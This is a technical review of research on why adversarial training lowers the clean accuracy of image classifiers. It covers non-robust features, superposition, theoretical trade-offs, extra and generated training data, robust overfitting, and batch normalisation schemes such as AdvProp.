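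In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on mislabelled images with shifted labels and tested them on robustified images. If the non-robust patterns were unrelated to the visible object, these networks should have done worse than chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet they scored 22% to 24%, about twice the chance rate of 11%. On CIFAR-10 they scored 11% to 14%, barely above the chance rate of 10%. This conclusion depends on the robustified images being free of non-robust features, which the AutoAttack results of Li and colleagues make doubtful.

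Li and colleagues object to calling non-robust features useful. They trained several kinds of model on robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes) and measured how much of its accuracy on natural images each kind kept. With non-robust images, a supervised classifier kept 65%, but a linear classifier on the features of a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures, kept only 14%. With robust images, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to supervised learning. They may well be right, but a supervised classifier that stops using these shortcuts still loses the test accuracy they provided.

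The edited images also give a rough idea of what the features retain. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, matching the original image's features produced a picture that resembled the original with the adversarially trained network but not with the standard one. Pictures that look nothing alike can therefore have nearly identical features in a standard network, while the adversarially trained network seems to preserve more of what a person sees. But its features barely move when pixels change by ε, so they cannot record detail that fine. So whether a network has more or less information about its input after adversarial training depends on whether one counts visible content or sensitivity to small changes.

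Li and colleagues describe the robust images as having distinct edges and sensible colours, and the non-robust ones as looking like noise. This fits the idea that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, but looking at the images is a weak test, since textures such as fur and bark have edges too. A better test is to combine the outline of one class with the texture of another in the same image and see which determines the prediction.

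### Features that share neurons

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to how networks store features rather than to what the features respond to. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes the features to interfere with each other.

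Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 others. Raising one of the others by 0.1 changes the target's reading by 0.005, and the network can learn a negative offset that cancels errors of that size. An adversary who raises all 40 by 0.1 at once changes the reading by 0.2. Ordinary images rarely raise all 40 together, but an adversary can search for a change that does.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of units, which roughly counts the features stored per unit. (The printed formula divides by n, their symbol for the number of features, but then the result could hardly exceed 1.) When the features were made rarer, superposition increased. Vulnerability also rose, apart from a dip where the features settled into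 pairs pointing in opposite directions. With the same data, adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. In one comparison, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the adversarially trained one.

Nobody can count the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition indirectly in ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of active components, on networks that had been adversarially trained to different degrees. Reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation, but the activations of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the features overlap. In a separate measurement,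 multi-step attacks raised the average number of active components in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if an adversary exploits many small overlaps, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

On this account, clean accuracy falls because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features. This is an inference, since the toy network reconstructs its input rather than classifying it, and the ResNet-18 experiments did not vary superposition directly.

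### Does the change cause the errors?

The experiments so far leave little doubt that adversarial training changes the features a model learns. Showing that this change causes errors on clean images requires an experiment that alters only the features.

Constructing the robustified dataset lowers accuracy too much by itself for the 85.40% clean accuracy from training on it to show whether removing non-robust features loses a few points. The control images retain the features of a standard network, including non-robust ones, and training on them still lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 87.68%. That is a loss of 7.6 points, compared with 9.9 for the robustified images. When the construction starts from noise, the robustified images do better than the control, with 84.10% against 45.60%.

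The mislabelled dataset gives better evidence that non-robust features can produce correct answers on clean images, but it doesn't show that a network without them must make more errors, because the remaining features might be enough.

In a simple model, Ilyas and colleagues could derive the effect exactly. They consider two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same variances. The standard classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance σ². In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training keeps the means and replaces each variance with

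$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where 1/λ shrinks to zero as the budget does. Take one coordinate with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The latter is the better predictor, but a small push reverses it. The standard weights are 1 and 20. With 1/λ = 0.1, the new variances are about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.3 now leaves an accuracy of 77% instead of 33%, while the error on clean inputs rises from 1.3% to 9.2%. In this case the shift away from the fragile feature is the whole cause of the loss, much as Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had concluded from a similar model.

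Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which the same shift doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Standard training on this data produces an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training ignores one of the predictive coordinates and produces a boundary that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Dropping a non-robust feature raises the clean error only if the other features can't replace it, which depends on the dataset.

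For a real network, a cleaner test would be to freeze the features after adversarial training and retrain only the last layer on clean images. If accuracy rose to that of a network with standard training, the features would still contain the necessary information, and the earlier loss of accuracy would come from how the last layer combined them. If it didn't, the features would have lost some of that information or would hold it in a form that a linear layer can't use. The training schedule of Xie and colleagues ended with clean images but retrained every layer, so it can't separate these cases.

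## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that every robust classifier must lose accuracy because nothing else in image data can replace the non-robust features. Others argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but that current training methods are inadequate or there are too few training images to find it. If the second group is right, better methods or more data should recover the lost accuracy.

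### A distribution that forces a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a two-class problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is weak and comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

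With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

An ℓ∞ adversary that can move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature towards the wrong class. This changes the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The percentages are the same for any d above 36, because ε = 6/√d is then less than 1.

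Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The bound holds because the attack makes inputs from opposite classes look alike. Take an input from class +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, its weak features have exactly the distribution of class −1. A clean input from class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong looks just the same, so the classifier must treat the two alike although their labels differ. Clean inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at least four fifths of them right. It therefore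 gets at least four fifths of the matching attacked inputs wrong. Those make up 95% of the data, which leaves at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (The attacked inputs whose strong feature was already wrong don't raise this maximum.)

More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for slightly larger η, standard training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives p for both. Clean accuracy therefore falls by nearly five points even though adversarial training works perfectly.

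They looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. Standard training on only the more strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. This supports the mechanism, but only for linear classifiers on very simple images.

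### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels in each of four datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The datasets include SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

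| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, though Yang and colleagues first removed a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

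If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. It assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. A clean image is at least 2r from every other class, so after a perturbation of size r it is still within r of its own class and at least r from the others. For the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation size. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the normal distributions overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so no such r exists. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

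That conclusion is stronger than the measurements allow. They cover only the images in the datasets, not every image that could occur, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Separation in ℓ∞ distance is also easy to achieve, because two images count as far apart if they differ enough in just one of their thousands of pixel values. Most pairs of photographs of the same kind of object are probably far apart by this measure too. If so, a dataset with randomly assigned labels would also be separated, even though nobody could learn a useful classifier from it. The perturbation budget may also be less harmless than the distances suggest, since raters in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues could no longer recognise some perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

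Even if the classifier exists, training may not find it. The construction requires the location of every possible image of each class, but a training set contains only a sample. This limitation matters even for linear classifiers on separated data. The number of examples needed for good clean accuracy doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a lower bound for robust learning that does. Computation can also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a problem, constructed by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

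Yang and colleagues then looked at where real networks fall short. This is the clean accuracy of some of their networks, with TRADES at β = 6:

| Dataset | Training method | Training images (%) | Test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 100.00 | 93.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 99.84 | 83.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 98.93 | 84.46 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 97.72 | 93.47 |
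| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 96.22 | 90.33 |
| Restricted ImageNet | TRADES | 93.34 | 88.92 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the loss of accuracy appears only on test images, which suggests that the networks could represent a good classifier but generalise poorly. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES lowers accuracy by 4.6 points on test images and by 4.4 on training images, so better generalisation could recover little of the loss. Yang and colleagues emphasise poor generalisation, but their figures support that explanation much better for CIFAR-10 than for Restricted ImageNet.

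They also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of their best robust method from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for a standard network with dropout. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network reached 86.43%, still 7.4 points below its standard counterpart.

### How correct data can raise the error

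Raghunathan and colleagues explained in 2019 how adversarial training could generalise worse even when the ideal predictor is both accurate and robust. They built a regression problem where the inputs are nearly always whole numbers and the target is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus noise. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. An adversary can shift an input by less than a half, which doesn't change the rounded value.

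With 40 training examples, standard training finds a straight line. The line is wrong between the whole numbers, but inputs rarely fall there, so its error is low. Adversarial training requires a flat step around each training point. Fitting these steps takes a more complicated curve, which goes wrong at whole numbers missing from the sample. With 25,000 examples, every whole number is in the sample, and adversarial training finds a curve close to the true staircase, with lower clean error than standard training. The training loss is convex, so failed optimisation can't explain the lower accuracy of adversarial training with few examples.

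When the true function was made flat, adversarial training helped at every sample size, because the robust predictor was also the simple one. The effect seems to depend on whether robustness requires a more complicated function than fitting the common inputs does.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that it would vanish with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues had found instead that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when images were few, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when the training set was larger. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to their own better initialisation. The disagreement on CIFAR-10 remains, and that dataset's 50,000 training images are too few to show where either trend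 ends.

A year later, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that even one correctly labelled extra training example can raise the clean error. They used a linear regression with three weights and no noise, fitted by choosing the shortest weight vector that matches the data exactly. This choice stands in for the tendency of larger models to find simple solutions.

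Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. The shortest weight vector that fits is (0, 0, 1), so the learner gets the second and third weights right and the first wrong. Now let an adversary add (1, 1, −1) to any input. This never changes the true target, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The perturbed training input is therefore (1, 1, 0), still with target 1. To fit it as well, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest weight vector that does this is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right before, is now wrong by 0.5.

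Which learner does better depends on how large the features usually are. The features in this example are uncorrelated, so the test error is the squared error in each weight times the mean square of its feature, summed over the weights. If the mean squares are 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, the standard learner has a test error of 1 and the learner with the extra example has a test error of 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. If both mean squares were 1, the extra example would reduce the test error from 1 to 0.5.

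In general, the clean error of the standard learner minus that of the learner with extra data is

$$v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

where v is the part of the true weights that only the extra data reveal, w is the part that stays unknown, and Σ is the matrix of average products of the features. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the difference is −1.75. The first term can never be negative and measures what the learner gains from the new information. The second can be negative, since fitting the new information may push the estimate off in directions that the data don't pin down. If the data determine all the weights, w is zero and the extra example can't do harm.

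Unlike in the trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues, a robust predictor with zero error exists in this example, and training would find it with enough data. Training a neural network doesn't literally select the shortest weight vector, so the example shows that such a loss of accuracy is possible but doesn't show that it happens on CIFAR-10.

### Robust self-training

If too little data causes the loss of accuracy, unlabelled images might help, since they are much easier to collect. Robust self-training first trains a standard network on the labelled images and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones. It then trains a new network on both sets, with a training loss that covers the clean images and their perturbed versions. The standard network is fragile, but it is accurate on clean images, so most pseudo-labels are correct.

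In the three-weight example, the pseudo-labels are the predictions of the standard learner, whose weights are (0, 0, 1). The new learner must fit the labelled example and make the same prediction when the adversary perturbs it, so its third weight must be 1 and its first two must add up to 1. Within these constraints, it chooses the weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the pseudo-labels. Since the second feature is usually larger, changing the second weight would affect the predictions more, so the learner mostly changes the first. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with an error of 0.09, compared with 1 for standard training and 2.75 for training with the perturbed example alone.

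Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this kind of regression, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard learner, and its robust error equals its clean error. The clean error can't rise because the true weights satisfy the constraints, so choosing the permitted solution closest to the standard one can't move the learner further from the truth. The proof assumes a linear model, targets without noise, perturbations that never change the target and an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs.

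The CIFAR-10 experiments used WideResNet-28-10 networks and 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
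| TRADES | none | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Adversarial training gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 12.7 points of robustness. The pseudo-labels seem to be essential for clean accuracy. Robust consistency training also uses the unlabelled images but only penalises predictions that change under perturbation, and it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. The unlabelled images matter just as much. When Yang and colleagues ran robust self-training with labelled images only, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 83.9% and 85.1%.

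The unlabelled images help standard training too, so the fairer comparison is with a standard network that used the same images. By that comparison, robust self-training reduced the loss from 7.9 points to 4.6, or by about two fifths. Measured against the original standard network, the loss fell to 3.4 points.

Adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy when the perturbations were rotations and small shifts of the image. Training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for standard training, and robust self-training raised this to 95.8%. So whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends on the type of perturbation, as one would expect from the staircase problem.

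### Generated images

Diffusion models can supply new images when no suitable collection exists. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used an existing diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, to generate up to 50 million more. (A different Wang group produced the web-scale ImageNet models.) They specified a class for each generated image, which served as its label. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with TRADES, mixing original and generated images in every batch, and kept the number of training steps the same regardless of how many generated images they used.

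| Generated images | Best clean accuracy (%) | Final clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at best checkpoint (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 82.59 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 87.47 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 90.58 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 90.89 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 91.15 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack. The first 500,000 images raised the best clean accuracy by 6.2 points, but the next 49.5 million raised it by only half a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to use all the images. Training for longer with 20 million images brought clean accuracy to about 92.5%, and a larger network trained for longer on 50 million reached 93.25%.

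Image quality also mattered. It was measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Increasing the number of denoising steps from five to twenty lowered the FID of a million generated images from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised clean accuracy from 88.92% to 91.12%.

The generated images also changed the effect of the TRADES weight β. With a million of them, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.46% and lowered robustness by one point. Raising β from 5 to 8 lowered both clean accuracy and robustness. More stability in training therefore no longer improved robustness on unseen images.

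A generator trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier can still make up for the shortage of data. It adds no new photographs, but it seems to fill in plausible variations between the existing ones, which adversarial training alone doesn't teach the classifier. The size of the benefit depends on the generator. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training without generated images gave 51.56% clean accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised this to 53.62%, while a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 65.19%. Most of the larger gain presumably comes from the extra photographs used to train the second generator. The large gains on CIFAR-10 therefore may not carry over to datasets whose images are harder to generate.

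A diffusion model's internal features may be useful as well as its images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains classifiers to match these features, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

### Robust overfitting

The table above also shows accuracy falling late in training when there are no generated images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) discovered this effect and named it robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Training a standard network for longer usually improves its performance on test images, or at least does not make it worse. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the test error under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the training error kept falling. On ImageNet, the test error under attack rose from 62.7% to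 85.5%. The effect also appeared on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and in TRADES.

The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early and keep the most robust checkpoint. With early stopping, plain adversarial training had a robust error of 43.2%, which matched the 43.4% published for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress of newer methods had therefore come from the choice of when to stop training. Rice and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy on the test set, which makes their best figures slightly optimistic. Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, sometimes did better.

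Robust overfitting accounts for little of the lost clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained without generated images, clean accuracy ended only 2.0 points below its best value, while robust accuracy dropped by 9.1 points. Even the best clean accuracy, 84.55%, is at least ten points below that of a standard WideResNet-28-10. Adding 500,000 or more generated images nearly eliminated robust overfitting, and it also raised clean accuracy by much more than early stopping can recover.

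### When more data hurts

In some models of the problem, more data can increase the clean loss. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a linear classifier whose loss is the negative of its margin. They found that the effect of more data depends on the adversary's strength, ε. With a weak adversary, more data always reduces the expected clean loss. When ε is slightly below μ, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the training set grows. When ε is at least μ, the loss keeps rising once the training set is large enough.

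The last case can be shown in one dimension. Robust training averages the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, moves this average towards zero by ε (past zero if ε is larger than the average), and uses the sign of the result as the classifier's direction. Suppose μ = 1, the standard deviation is 2 and ε = 1.2. With thousands of examples the average is almost exactly 1, so the result is about −0.2 and the classifier points the wrong way. With a single example the average is so noisy that the classifier points the right way about 63% of the time. More data therefore makes the classifier worse in this example, because it reduces the noise that sometimes changes the sign to the correct one.

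Part of this is an artefact of the loss, which favours a classifier that points the wrong way over one that sensibly ignores the feature. But Min and colleagues found a similar effect when they counted errors instead. In their second model, positive and negative points sit at heights μ and −μ at each whole number on a line, and the classifier's boundary can have a different height at each number. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, making a positive point at height 0.2 robust requires lowering the boundary there to −0.3, which puts the negative point at −0.2 on the wrong side. Where there are no training points, the boundary stays at zero and classifies both points correctly, so training data at a new number adds errors. If ε is below 2μ, this never happens and the clean error is zero at any sample size.

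Both results depend on an adversary strong enough to move an input at least halfway to the other class. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the usual budgets are far too small for that in pixel space, although they may be large enough to overwhelm individual weak features. Min and colleagues also found the effect in support vector machines and linear regression but did not test neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' networks rose until it levelled off, as in the weak regime.

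### How much of the gap has more data closed?

For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training without extra images reaches at best about 84.6% clean accuracy. With 20 million generated images and longer training, it reaches 92.4%. With standard training, the same architecture scores 94.8% to 96.0%, depending on the source, so the gap has shrunk by about 70% to 77%, from 10–11.5 points to 2.3–3.6 points. Part of this reduction comes from the longer training.

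The best clean accuracy that Wang and colleagues list for adversarial training on CIFAR-100 without generated images is 60.86%, from a network much larger than their WideResNet-28-10. With 50 million generated images, their WideResNet-28-10 reaches 72.58%. This closes roughly three fifths of the gap to the 80.75% that its counterpart reaches with standard training.

Small training sets probably explain most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. If most of the loss were inherent in the data distribution, adding generated images could not have recovered so much clean accuracy while also raising robustness. The cause of the last few points of loss is less certain. It could be a real trade-off of the kind Tsipras and colleagues described, imperfect generated images, or networks that are still too small. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was larger than Wang and colleagues' and was trained on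 300 million generated images, six times as many, but its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher.

The evidence is weaker for larger photographs. ImageNet has far more training images than CIFAR-10, but robust models trained on it still average 8.5 points below standard ones, and the ViT-g/14 trained on web-scale data remains 7.1 points below the best standard model. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES loses most of its accuracy on the training images, and a shortage of data can't explain that loss.

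The CIFAR gaps also don't account for what a standard network would gain from extra images. A standard WideResNet-28-10 gained 1.2 points from 500,000 unlabelled images. If it gained the same amount from 20 million generated images, the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 would be between 3.5 and 4.8 points, and more data would have closed somewhat less of the original gap than the headline figures suggest.

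## Do clean and perturbed inputs interfere through shared normalisation?

Batch normalisation may contribute to the accuracy loss on ImageNet, much of which a shortage of data does not explain. Its shared averages may suit neither clean nor perturbed images. Xie and Yuille proposed this in their two-domain hypothesis, which is that clean and perturbed images come from different domains and that networks with ordinary batch normalisation fail to learn a unified representation of them.

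Xie and Yuille proposed the hypothesis to explain an unexpected result. They trained ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget. Each batch contained clean images and their perturbed copies. They then trained further networks with progressively fewer clean images and tested each network with PGD.

| Clean images kept (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 10-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under 2,000-step PGD (%) |
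|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| 80 | 77.4 | 56.8 | 20.3 |
| 60 | 75.5 | 54.6 | 15.3 |
| 40 | 73.9 | 54.1 | 29.1 |
| 20 | 68.0 | 54.6 | 32.1 |
| 0 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |

Removing the clean images raised robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%, nearly doubling it. The abstract reports this as a rise of 18.3%, but the figure is in percentage points. The rise wasn't steady, and it doesn't appear under a ten-step PGD attack.

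This result concerns robustness. On clean accuracy, the ranking of the two networks was reversed. Compared with a standard ResNet-152, which scored 78.9%, the network trained on both clean and perturbed images with shared normalisation lost only 0.9 points, while the network trained on perturbed images alone lost 16.6. Any interference that shared normalisation caused here did little harm to accuracy on clean images.

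### One channel, worked through

Suppose the activations of one channel have mean 0 and variance 1 for clean images, and mean 2 and variance 1 for perturbed images. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and variance 2. Half of that variance comes from the spread within each group, and half from the distance between the group means. The layer subtracts 1 and divides by √2, or about 1.41. After this step, clean activations have mean −0.71 and standard deviation 0.71, instead of 0 and 1. Perturbed activations have mean +0.71 and the same standard deviation.

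This may do no harm. The running averages used at test time describe the same mixture, so a clean test image is normalised in the same way as a clean training image, and the later layers have had all of training to adapt. The layer's learned scale and offset can also undo the distortion. Multiplying by 1.41 and adding 1 returns the clean activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A single scale and offset can't give both clean and perturbed activations mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because the values that do so for the clean activations return the perturbed ones to mean 2. Two sets of scales and offsets, one adding 1 to the clean activations and the other subtracting 1 from the perturbed ones, would give both mean 0 and standard deviation 1, even though they still share normalisation statistics.

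In this example, training on perturbed images alone makes the mismatch worse. The running mean is then 2 and the running variance is 1, so the activations of a clean test image have mean −2 after normalisation, far from most training values.

### AdvProp

The obvious remedy is dual batch normalisation, which gives clean and perturbed images separate normalisation layers and shares everything else. Xie and Yuille's network reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images using the clean layers. It reached 38.3% under attack using the perturbed-image layers, close to the 39.2% from training on perturbed images alone.

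AdvProp, from Xie and colleagues, uses the same arrangement to improve ordinary accuracy rather than robustness. The main normalisation layers handle clean images and an auxiliary set handles perturbed ones. For each clean batch, AdvProp first attacks the network through the auxiliary layers to produce a perturbed copy. It then passes each batch through the network using its own normalisation layers, adds the two losses, and updates the weights to reduce the sum. The convolutional filters learn from both batches, while each set of normalisation layers learns from only one. At test time AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers, which leaves a network of the ordinary size.

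To test whether the separate normalisation layers matter, Xie and colleagues also trained networks on the same mixture with one shared set. These results are for EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional classifier, on ImageNet and three shifted test sets. ImageNet-C contains corrupted images and is scored by error, so lower is better. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that are hard to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture but keeps overall shapes.

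| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| Mixed, shared layers | 85.1 | 56.0 | 40.4 | 25.1 |
| AdvProp | 85.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |

AdvProp kept 0.6 points of its 0.7-point gain on ImageNet when the normalisation layers were shared. Separate layers contributed more on the shifted test sets, accounting for about half of the improvement on ImageNet-C, three fifths on ImageNet-A and a third on Stylized-ImageNet.

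Smaller networks benefit more from separate normalisation layers. With EfficientNet-B0, the smallest in the family, AdvProp beat shared layers by 0.9 points on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, mixed training with shared layers lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. With ResNet-200, the loss was 1.4 points and the gain was 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning one representation for both kinds of image. Architecture matters too, since even the largest ResNet lost accuracy with shared layers, while the large EfficientNets did not.

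AdvProp's reported gains on ImageNet are small and slightly overstated, because Xie and colleagues chose the best of four perturbation budgets for each network on the same validation set they report. At a fixed budget of 4/255, EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.1% accuracy with AdvProp and 77.3% with standard training. The gains on the shifted test sets are too large for this selection to explain.

Separate normalisation layers can also help with images altered in non-adversarial ways. Xie and colleagues added a third set of layers for images transformed by AutoAugment, a scheme of rotations, colour changes and similar operations. This raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% but did not help the two largest networks.

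When Xie and colleagues passed clean images through the auxiliary normalisation layers, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in EfficientNet-B0 and by 1.9 in EfficientNet-B7. They interpreted the drop as a measure of the distance between the distributions of clean and perturbed images. But the auxiliary layers also have their own scales and offsets, fitted to perturbed images during training, and these could cause the drop by themselves.

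### Statistics, or scale and offset?

Dual batch normalisation duplicates each layer's means and variances as well as its learned scale and offset. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) separated the effects of the two. The paper trained ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean and perturbed ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When clean and perturbed images shared all of these parameters and statistics, robust accuracy dropped to almost zero by the end of training. With dual batch normalisation, it stayed above 34%. Sharing the means and variances but keeping separate scales and offsets worked just as well.

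They also tried layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute the mean and variance within each image, so a perturbed image can't affect the statistics of a clean one. Under the two-domain hypothesis, shared layers should then work, but robust accuracy again fell to almost zero. It recovered once clean and perturbed images each had their own scale and offset.

Xie and Yuille had reported the opposite for group normalisation, with 39.0% robust accuracy from shared layers. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attacks. Xie and Yuille's attack pushed each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues' attack could push it towards any wrong class, which is harder to resist. This explanation seems plausible because the mixed networks in Xie and Yuille's experiments appeared robust until the attack was strong enough.

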